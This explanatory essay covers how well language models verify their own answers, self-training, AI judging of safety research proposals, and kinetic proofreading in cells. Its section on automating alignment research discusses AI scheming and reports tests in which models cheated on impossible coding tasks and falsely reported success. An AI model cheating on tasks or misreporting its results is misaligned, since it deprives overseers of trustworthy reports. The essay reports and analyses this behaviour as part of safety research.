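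Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they have already checked while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases are a poor measure of real checking, as the previous section explained, but the explanation is still plausible. A model that checks as it works will have fixed many of the errors it can recognise by the time it finishes, leaving mostly those it cannot. This would also explain why reasoning models can have almost no blind spot for planted errors and yet gain little from reviewing their finished answers.

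Part of the pattern is arithmetic, however. The verifier in the first section's worked example has a gain of 25 percentage points when the generator is right half the time, but only 3.3 points when it is right 95% of the time, because there are few errors left to remove. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, so the gain would be small even if the model judged its own work as well as it judged anyone else's. The rise in false-accept rates shows that arithmetic doesn't fully explain the pattern, but arithmetic does make the gains hard to compare.

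The comparison between families has a related problem. When a strong verifier checks other families, Lu and colleagues average its results over all the tested models in those families, including much weaker ones. If weaker models make more obvious errors, the verifier will look better on other models' answers than on its own, even if authorship makes no difference.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

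Weaker models' errors are easier to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models check one another's answers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model being checked had got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone don't explain the difference.

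Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2, even if it accepts every right answer. If half of the answers were right before the check, at most 55% of the accepted ones would be right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of up to 3.1, and up to 76% of the accepted answers would be right. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may have made this pair worse than most, but nearly all the verifiers were worse at detecting errors from stronger generators.

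Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of error generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When the researchers had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, it found fewer as the generators got stronger. This fits Li's suggestion, mentioned in the previous section, that stronger models make deeper errors.

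A verifier can therefore partly make up for a weaker generator. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B, but the difference was 2.5 points among the answers that GPT-4o accepted. A better verifier helps less when the generator is strong. With the strongest generators, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

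### Do models accept their own errors more often?

A study testing whether models are especially bad at spotting their own errors has to account for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each generator's errors are. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounted for both, using six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgements.

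All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers. The odds that they accepted their own were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for the verifier's leniency and the generator's persuasiveness. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and about 93% at 8.5.

A preference for familiar wording or style could produce the same result. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and found that the models also favoured their own right answers. On average, the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but it was 26 points stronger for Gemma 4 and slightly weaker for two other models. The evidence that models favour their own answers is much firmer than the evidence that they favour their own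 errors in particular.

A model can favour its own answers without recognising its own style. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem again and compare the result with the answer they were given. A model that does this will tend to accept any answer it would have given, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues had their models answer again without seeing the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. In a related analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were right. Hiding the author's name, or even the answer itself, cannot help much if the model repeats the mistake.

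These effects probably differ in size on other tasks. The six models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, but in a comparison of five models, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. Small models may also struggle with medical images more than larger ones would. The direction of the effect is likely to hold more widely, since Lu and colleagues found that self-verification did worst on text problems too, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. There is little evidence on leading commercial models. Zhou and colleagues included GPT-4o, and Tsui measured a blind spot of 41% in Claude Sonnet 4, but none of these studies tested the best models of late 2026.

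### Asking a more specific question

Jin and colleagues also found that the same model can catch more of its errors if it has to check something specific. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again without access to its original answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes a question about the image that would distinguish between them. For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask which side the shadow is on. The model answers this new question in a fresh context that contains neither earlier answer. It then decides which of the two earlier answers the observation supports, without being told which was the original.

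Averaged over the five sets of medical images, MirageCheck reduced the false-accept rate from 73% to 40%. The true-accept rate also fell, from about 84% to 62%, so some of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. By these averages, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance rose from about 1.15 to 1.57. If half of the answers were right before the check, the share of right answers among those accepted would rise from 53% to 61%. When the models used the verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-verification lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck left it almost unchanged at 41.3%.

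In a last experiment, Jin and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing evidence helped five of the models judge statements about the position of a marked region in an image, such as whether its centre was left or right of the middle. The models were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when given the region's vertical coordinate, which is no use for telling left from right, and 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question. This improvement suggests that the models had been missing information they needed, but they still often failed to use it when they had it.

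## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Language models corrected their own errors most reliably on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Computer scientists usually study a version called 3-SAT, in which each clause lists three conditions and a solution must meet at least one of them. The formula below has four variables and eight clauses. The right-hand column shows a check of the assignment in which x1 is false and x2, x3 and x4 are true.

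| Clause | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| x1 or x2 or x3 | x2 is true |
| x1 or x2 or not x3 | x2 is true |
| x1 or not x2 or x4 | x4 is true |
| not x2 or x3 or not x4 | x3 is true |
| not x1 or x2 or not x4 | x1 is false |
| not x1 or not x3 or x4 | x1 is false |
| not x1 or x3 or x4 | x1 is false |
| not x1 or not x2 or not x3 | x1 is false |

The check takes eight steps, one for each clause. Someone who starts with only the formula may have to try the possible assignments in turn. Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and only this one satisfies all eight clauses.

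Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments, while the number of steps needed to check one depends only on the number of clauses. An assignment for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes 400 steps to check, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better algorithms skip most of the assignments and often solve large formulas quickly, but there are still some formulas they can't solve in a practical amount of time.

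### P versus NP

In theoretical computer science, a problem counts as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of these easy problems. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it includes 3-SAT. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, finding a solution is easy whenever checking one is.

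*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to think that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without finding one, and such an algorithm would make every other problem in NP easy too. Neither reason is a proof, and the question remains open. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics, but according to the blog's post *Open No More* (2026), none of them brings an answer to P versus NP any closer.

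Later that month, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption about search, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), leaving out constant factors. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any c it falls below cn when the formula is large enough. Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered.

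The refutation means that search takes less computation than most computer scientists had assumed, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm offers nothing new for some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It also doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

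### Measuring the gap in a model

Complexity theory describes how the work grows with input size for the best possible algorithm on the hardest inputs, so it is a poor guide to how well a particular model checks a particular answer. The model can skip a clause or overlook a "not", and it may never have learned to check that kind of problem. Producing an answer can also be easy, as when a model that has read thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France gives the answer without any search.

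Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore measure the difference for each model and task. They define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement that comes from reweighting a generator's answers by a verifier's scores:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, and J is the average quality of the answers. For questions with a single right answer, J is accuracy. Reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by a weight based on its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. When a model scores its own answers, f and g are the same model.

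Suppose a model answers the same question many times and gives three different answers, A, B and C, of which only A is right. It then scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the scores serve as weights.

| Answer | Share of samples | Score | Share × score | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 57% |
| B (wrong) | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 29% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 14% |

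The gap is 17 percentage points. The right answer gets twice the weight of the wrong ones, so its odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, as they would after a check with a likelihood ratio of 2. But if the model scored A at 0.4, B at 0.8 and C at 0.2, the right answer's share would fall to 31%, and the gap would be minus 9 points. If the model always gave the same answer, the gap would be zero whatever the scores.

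In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues keep the answers that score above a threshold and discard the rest, so the gap is the same quantity as the verifier gain in the previous section. Because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point, they also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 17/60, or about 29%.

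### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chatbots. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models improved their accuracy by filtering their own answers if they reasoned before scoring them. The gains were modest, and in one comparison of Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, single scoring methods added 1.3 to 5.3 points. The smallest models mostly gained nothing, although one method added 3.4 points for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters.

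With some scoring methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the compute used to train the model. When one model checked another, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank as the generator got larger, which fits the finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect.

There was almost no gap on trivia. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own scores changed that by less than a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a question and checking the answer both depend on whether the model learned the fact in training.

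Sudoku should be a better case, since the general version of the puzzle is hard to solve and easy to check. Song and colleagues used 4×4 grids, which a verifier can check by confirming that no row, column or block repeats a number. Qwen2-72B solved the puzzles in 8.8% of attempts, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, that would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1%, and neither it nor the smaller versions gained anything from filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on examples of people checking mathematics but on few examples of people checking Sudokus. If so, a simple checking procedure is of little use to a model that has not learned to carry it out.

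### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

More recent work did find a gap for facts, under different conditions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models either to name the cure or to judge whether a given substance was the cure. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with further training, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, kept a gap throughout. After later training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

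Commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model could judge each claim separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would accept both or neither.

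The percentages for recall and recognition aren't directly comparable, because a guess will be the right verdict about half the time but almost never the right score. The researchers also supplied the wrong scores in the experiment, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which a model already finds plausible. This difference could explain why one study found a gap for facts and the other did not. A model may help settle someone else's dispute even if it can't improve its own answers.

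Davidson and colleagues also changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. The training data did not indicate that the old answer was now wrong. When checking a document, such a model could approve an outdated statement that it would not have written itself. Commercial models made a milder version of the same error on questions about the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

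### Training on self-judged answers

If a model has a positive gap, its judgements contain information that its answers don't yet reflect. Developers try to use that information through self-training. The model answers each question several times and scores its answers, and developers train it on the ones it accepted so that it gives similar answers more often. They can repeat the process without an answer key.

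In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose training reproduces the reweighted shares exactly and the scores never change. The right answer's share would rise from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. With the alternative scores, which favour the wrong answer B, it would fall from 40% to 31%, then 20%, then 11%. An answer the model never gives would stay at zero, because the process only multiplies existing shares. Repeated selection therefore concentrates the model on one of the answers it already gives to each question, right or wrong.

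Song and colleagues' results with Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K fit this picture. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Self-training made the models more likely to produce at least one right answer when they were allowed a few attempts, but less likely when they were allowed many, probably because they had stopped giving some right answers that used to turn up occasionally. Some of the improvement in the first round came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better judgement.

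Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical description of this slowdown. They track two quantities during training. One, Uₛ, is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers. The other, Uᵥ, is its average uncertainty about the answers it selects after scoring several candidates. Lower values mean better performance, and the difference between the two, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, drives the improvement. In the simplest version of the model:

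rate of change of Uₛ = −a × k × G

rate of change of Uᵥ = −b × k × G

The constants a and b determine how fast the ordinary and the selected answers improve, and k sets the overall pace. Sun and colleagues assume that a is larger than b, so the ordinary answers catch up. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes the decline exponential:

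G after time t = G₀ × e^(−k(a − b)t)

final Uₛ = initial Uₛ − G₀ × a / (a − b)

Suppose the ordinary answers start with an uncertainty of 1.0 and the selected ones with 0.8, and the ordinary answers improve three times as fast. The ordinary answers then improve by a total of 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.3, so both end at 0.7. If the gap halves in every round, half of that improvement comes in the first round and a quarter in the second. If the selected answers didn't improve at all, the ordinary ones would stop at 0.8. A model with a larger initial gap can improve more, but there is always a limit, and more rounds only bring the model closer to it. The full version also allows for a gap that never closes completely.

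Sun and colleagues chose these equations because they describe the process well, rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. The curves fit their measurements on several models, but they measured the model's own uncertainty, so a model that becomes more confident in a wrong answer counts as improving. The training procedure also reduces uncertainty directly. Their results are therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how accurate a model can become. They also found that it makes little difference when in training developers use a limited amount of outside judgement.

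### Puzzles harder than the training set

Self-training would be more valuable if training on easy problems taught a model to solve hard ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this at Google with Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model judged each of its answers several times and learned to prefer those it had mostly accepted over those it had mostly rejected. For comparison, the researchers also trained it with its answers checked against the true solutions.

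| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgements | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds, own judgements | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, true solutions | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round of each, true solutions last | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

Some of what the model learned carried over, since its score on the hardest puzzles nearly doubled after three rounds of judging itself. But a single round with the true solutions did better than those three rounds at every level of difficulty. When a second round of self-training moved on to puzzles with four or five people, the overall score reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when the second round used true solutions.

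Qi and colleagues also checked whether self-training had expanded the range of puzzles the model could solve. Self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This suggests that the model mostly learned to solve more consistently the puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

The larger Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the result with true solutions when it wrote feedback on its answers and revised them, instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Training on these revisions raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with true solutions. The difference might disappear in still larger models, which the study did not test. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 7.8% before training and at best 8.4% after judging itself, and some settings lowered its score.

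The gains were also smaller with more varied training questions. After self-training on a broad collection of reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems and did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues think the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, although they could not separate this from the effect of the different mix of questions.

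### Judging research proposals

Anyone can check a model's answer to a puzzle against the solution. Much valuable work has no such test, including choosing which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models share experienced researchers' judgement about proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher had reported strong confidence and given scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference.

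The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label in 60% of cases. The other models' results could all be explained by guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the label in 77% of cases, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the label.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of good judgement. It amounts to about 55 of the 92 pairs, nine more than guessing would get on average. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing this well would be about one half. The true chance is probably lower, because each model's score is an average over two versions of the prompt and both orders of the proposals. Fable 5 also showed some sign of real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer and improved by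 the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later, was among the models whose scores guessing could explain.

Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their results by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison.

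The human benchmark has limits too. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selection for confidence, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 had used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. No one carried out the proposed projects to see which produced useful results. A model that disagrees with the labels could in principle be right, although nothing in the data suggests that this happened.

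### Should AI check alignment research?

The quality of such judgements matters because some researchers want AI systems to do much of alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The main argument for automating this research is speed. Baig and colleagues point out that AI is already accelerating the development of more capable AI, so safety research done at human speed may fall further and further behind the new risks.

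One plan is for developers to start by confirming that a fairly weak AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden goal. That agent would help gather evidence about whether a slightly stronger successor is scheming, and the successor would do the same for the next agent. People would hand over more of the work as the agents improved. If each step is small enough, every agent might be able to do the research needed for the next step.

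*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could fail even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. In their account, before developers deploy a new agent, the research has to give them an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. The estimate has to show a low risk and be well calibrated, so that agents judged 99% likely to be safe are safe about 99% of the time.

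The next premise is that such an estimate depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't safely test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it reveals about the agent they want to deploy. They then have to combine many such results. Suppose that each of ten papers alone would double the odds that an agent is safe. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may raise the odds little more than one paper would, even if none of them contains a mistake.

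From this, Bowkis and colleagues infer that safety estimates will contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents produce them. They then argue that the errors of AI agents will be harder to detect, for five reasons:

- Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
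- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review, with more hidden connections between the results.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be too difficult for people to follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's special relativity led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue, however, that in alignment research a mistaken estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The agents would therefore have to do this kind of work well the first time, and training them on human approval can't ensure that if people approve of flawed work.

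The weakest part of the argument is the comparison between human and AI errors, which rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tests show that models can produce misleading work, but because the testers caught it, they are not evidence that reviewers would miss such errors in alignment research. The claim that alignment research is hard to judge has better support. In the TASTE study, even experienced researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance on most proposals, and models did no better at predicting the researchers' clearest preferences.

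Bowkis and colleagues see two ways that automation might still work, each with an unsolved problem. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need some way to know that it had. Or they could break a difficult judgement into easier parts for people to check, but some parts would still need expert judgement, and existing methods don't account for errors that the parts have in common.

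Both approaches can be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and seeing whether non-experts reach the right verdict with an AI system's help. Another option is to give agents research questions that people answered only after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know the answers but the agents don't. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer hidden connections to consider.

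## How do cells copy more accurately than molecular recognition allows?

When a language model checks its own answer, it often makes the same mistake again, so the check adds little. Cells also repeat a check when they copy genetic information, but in three copying tasks the repeat can cut errors a hundredfold or more.

In DNA replication, DNA polymerase, an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction), builds a new strand of DNA using an old one as a template. The units of DNA, called nucleotides, come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. The enzyme should pair A with T and G with C.

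The other two tasks are part of making proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions in groups of three nucleotides called codons, most of which stand for one of 20 amino acids. The ribosome, a large molecular machine, reads the codons in order and joins the amino acids. Amino acids don't fit codons directly, so each one arrives on a transfer RNA, a small adaptor with three nucleotides that match the codon. An enzyme must first attach the right amino acid to each transfer RNA, which biochemists call charging it. The ribosome must then select the transfer RNA that matches the next codon.

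| Copying task | What has to match | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| DNA replication in bacteria | A new nucleotide and the one opposite it on the old strand | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion |
| Charging transfer RNA | An amino acid and its transfer RNA | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Reading messenger RNA | A transfer RNA and the next codon | About 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 28,000 |

The DNA figure is the overall error rate from Fersht (1982), *Chemical Basis of Biological Specificity*, and the charging figure is from the review *Biochemistry of Aminoacyl tRNA Synthetase and tRNAs and Their Engineering*. For reading messenger RNA, *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs* gives a usual error rate of 1 in 2,000 in living cells. *Did Amino Acid Side Chain Reactivity Dictate the Composition and Timing* gives a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 28,000, depending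 on the codon. Even at 1 in 2,000, about 86% of proteins with 300 amino acids would contain no reading error.

### Telling valine from isoleucine

In the 1950s, the chemist Linus Pauling argued that some amino acids are too similar for an enzyme to tell apart reliably. Isoleucine differs from valine only by an extra methylene group, a carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms. The enzyme that attaches isoleucine to its transfer RNA, isoleucyl-tRNA synthetase, has a pocket that fits isoleucine. Valine is smaller, so it also fits, though it binds less tightly.

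Accounts of Pauling's estimate differ. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Kinetic Proofreading in Biosynthetic Pathways* (Ehrenberg and Blomberg, 1980) reports that he thought the enzyme could hardly get its error rate below a few percent. The review *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* gives his figure as about 1 in 200. Both are far above the rate that the biochemist Robert Loftfield later measured in living cells, where valine replaced isoleucine in a protein about once in 3,000 times.

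The ribosome has a similar problem. In *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win*, Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025) estimate that a matching transfer RNA binds more strongly than a near match by one or two hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between molecules. They also estimate that near matches outnumber the right transfer RNA by about four to one. If the ribosome tested each transfer RNA only once, more than 5% of the amino acids would be wrong. Even at 5%, only about one in five million chains of 300 amino acids would be free of errors.

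### The limit on one act of recognition

Suppose that right and wrong molecules are equally common and bind to an enzyme equally fast, but that the enzyme holds the right ones more tightly. The difference in tightness is a difference in binding free energy, ΔG. If binding has time to reach equilibrium, right molecules will occupy the enzyme more often than wrong ones by the factor

d = exp(ΔG/RT)

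where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. This is the *discrimination factor*. Since both kinds bind equally fast, the wrong ones must fall off d times as fast.

A bound molecule can either fall off or go on to react. Let q be the rate at which right molecules fall off and k the rate at which bound molecules of either kind react. A right molecule then reacts with probability k/(k + q) and a wrong one with probability k/(k + dq). These are the true-accept rate β and the false-accept rate α of the test, so its likelihood ratio is:

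β/α = (k + dq) / (k + q)

The ratio is close to 1 when the reaction is very fast, because nearly every molecule reacts before it can fall off. As the reaction slows, the ratio approaches d but never exceeds it. An enzyme may also make the wrong molecule react more slowly. Ehrenberg and Blomberg count that difference as part of ΔG, so the limit still holds.

At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and each tenfold increase in d requires another 5.7 kJ/mol. A single test would therefore need a difference of about 23 kJ/mol to achieve an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Fersht reports that a methylene group's binding energy was typically 2 to 4 kJ/mol in experiments on simple compounds, which makes d between 2 and 5. Measurements on the charging enzymes gave 13 to 14 kJ/mol, or a d of roughly 190 to 280. *Naturally Occurring Isoleucyl-tRNA Synthetase without tRNA-dependent Pre-transfer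 Editing* reports somewhat lower factors for isoleucine and valine, 118 and 150 for two versions of the enzyme.

Enzymes therefore recognise molecules better than expected from simple chemistry, which partly answers Pauling's puzzle. But a factor of 100 to 300 still leaves an error rate well above the observed one.

Researchers can measure d even though no working enzyme reaches it. *Genetic code* describes experiments that varied the magnesium concentration to change how accurately the ribosome reads codons. When the researchers plotted reading efficiency against accuracy, the points fell on a straight line. Extending the line to zero efficiency gives d, the accuracy at which the ribosome would no longer accept even the right transfer RNA.

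### Why extra steps are not enough

It might seem that an enzyme could simply test each molecule twice, so that two steps with a d of 100 would give a ratio of 10,000. Ehrenberg and Blomberg prove that extra steps alone cannot do this. In a chain of reversible steps, each step slows the flow of molecules much as a resistor slows an electric current, and the resistances add up. If step i has resistance rᵢ for right molecules and dᵢ × rᵢ for wrong ones, then:

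overall ratio = (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The overall ratio is a weighted average of the individual factors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Two steps with a d of 100 give an overall ratio of 100. Adding a step with a d of 10 to a step with a d of 100 and equal resistance lowers the ratio to 55.

Ehrenberg and Blomberg then add a discard branch, a side exit that lets molecules leave partway along the chain. If no fuel drives it, the overall ratio still cannot exceed d. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many reactions in the cell, can act as fuel only because cells keep its concentration far above equilibrium with its breakdown products. The same is true of GTP, a related fuel that the ribosome uses. Pavlov, Liljas and Ehrenberg (2017), in *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club*, cite an estimate that bacteria keep GTP about a billion times above equilibrium.

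### The mechanism of Hopfield and Ninio

The physicist John Hopfield showed how cells could beat the limit in *Kinetic proofreading* (1974). Jacques Ninio independently published a scheme in 1975 that used the same mathematical principle with a slightly different arrangement of reactions. Hopfield's version has four stages:

1. **Binding.** A molecule binds to the enzyme or ribosome. It may fall off again, and wrong molecules do so d times as fast as right ones.
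2. **Driven step.** If the molecule stays long enough, a reaction that uses fuel moves it and the enzyme into a high-energy state. The reaction releases so much energy that it almost never runs backwards.
3. **Second chance to fall off.** From the high-energy state, the molecule can leave through a separate exit. Wrong molecules again leave faster, at best by the same factor d. A molecule that leaves has to start again from the beginning.
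4. **Product.** A molecule that doesn't leave becomes part of the copy.

Suppose d = 100 and there are equal numbers of right and wrong molecules. If the driven step is slow enough for the first test to work at its best, 100 wrong molecules reach the high-energy state for every 10,000 right ones. If a right molecule in this state is as likely to leave as to become product, about 5,000 of the right molecules become product. The wrong ones leave 100 times as fast, so only 1 in 101 of them, or about one molecule, becomes product. The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

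Making the exit faster relative to the last stage brings the error rate closer to 1 in 10,000, or 1/d², although the enzyme then discards more right molecules as well. Each further proofreading step can reduce the error by another factor of up to d. With n such steps, the lowest possible error rate is:

1 / d^(n+1)

With d = 100, two proofreading steps could reduce the error rate to one in a million. Pavlov and colleagues note that the fuel's distance from equilibrium also limits accuracy, no matter how many steps are added.

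The second test can be identical to the first and still remove most of the remaining errors, because random thermal motion determines when a bound molecule falls off. A wrong molecule that stayed long enough to pass the first test is therefore no more likely than any other wrong molecule to pass the second.

### What the driven step does

The fuel ensures that the tests happen in order, but it does not help distinguish right molecules from wrong ones. In Hopfield's scheme, the driven step can happen at the same rate for both kinds, and all the discrimination comes from how fast they fall off.

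Without a driving force, molecules could skip the first test. Any chemical reaction can run in reverse, so the step that releases molecules from the enzyme's later state could also let them bind there directly from the surrounding fluid. They would then face only the second test. Koslover and colleagues calculated the effect of changing the driving force in a model of the ribosome. With no driving force, most molecules that reach the later state bind to it directly, and the difference in binding at the first stage has no effect on the error rate, which leaves the ribosome with a single test.

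*The energy relay* (Hopfield, 1980) explains that molecules almost never enter the later state directly from outside because its energy is so high. The driven step supplies the energy to reach it, but only to molecules that are already bound.

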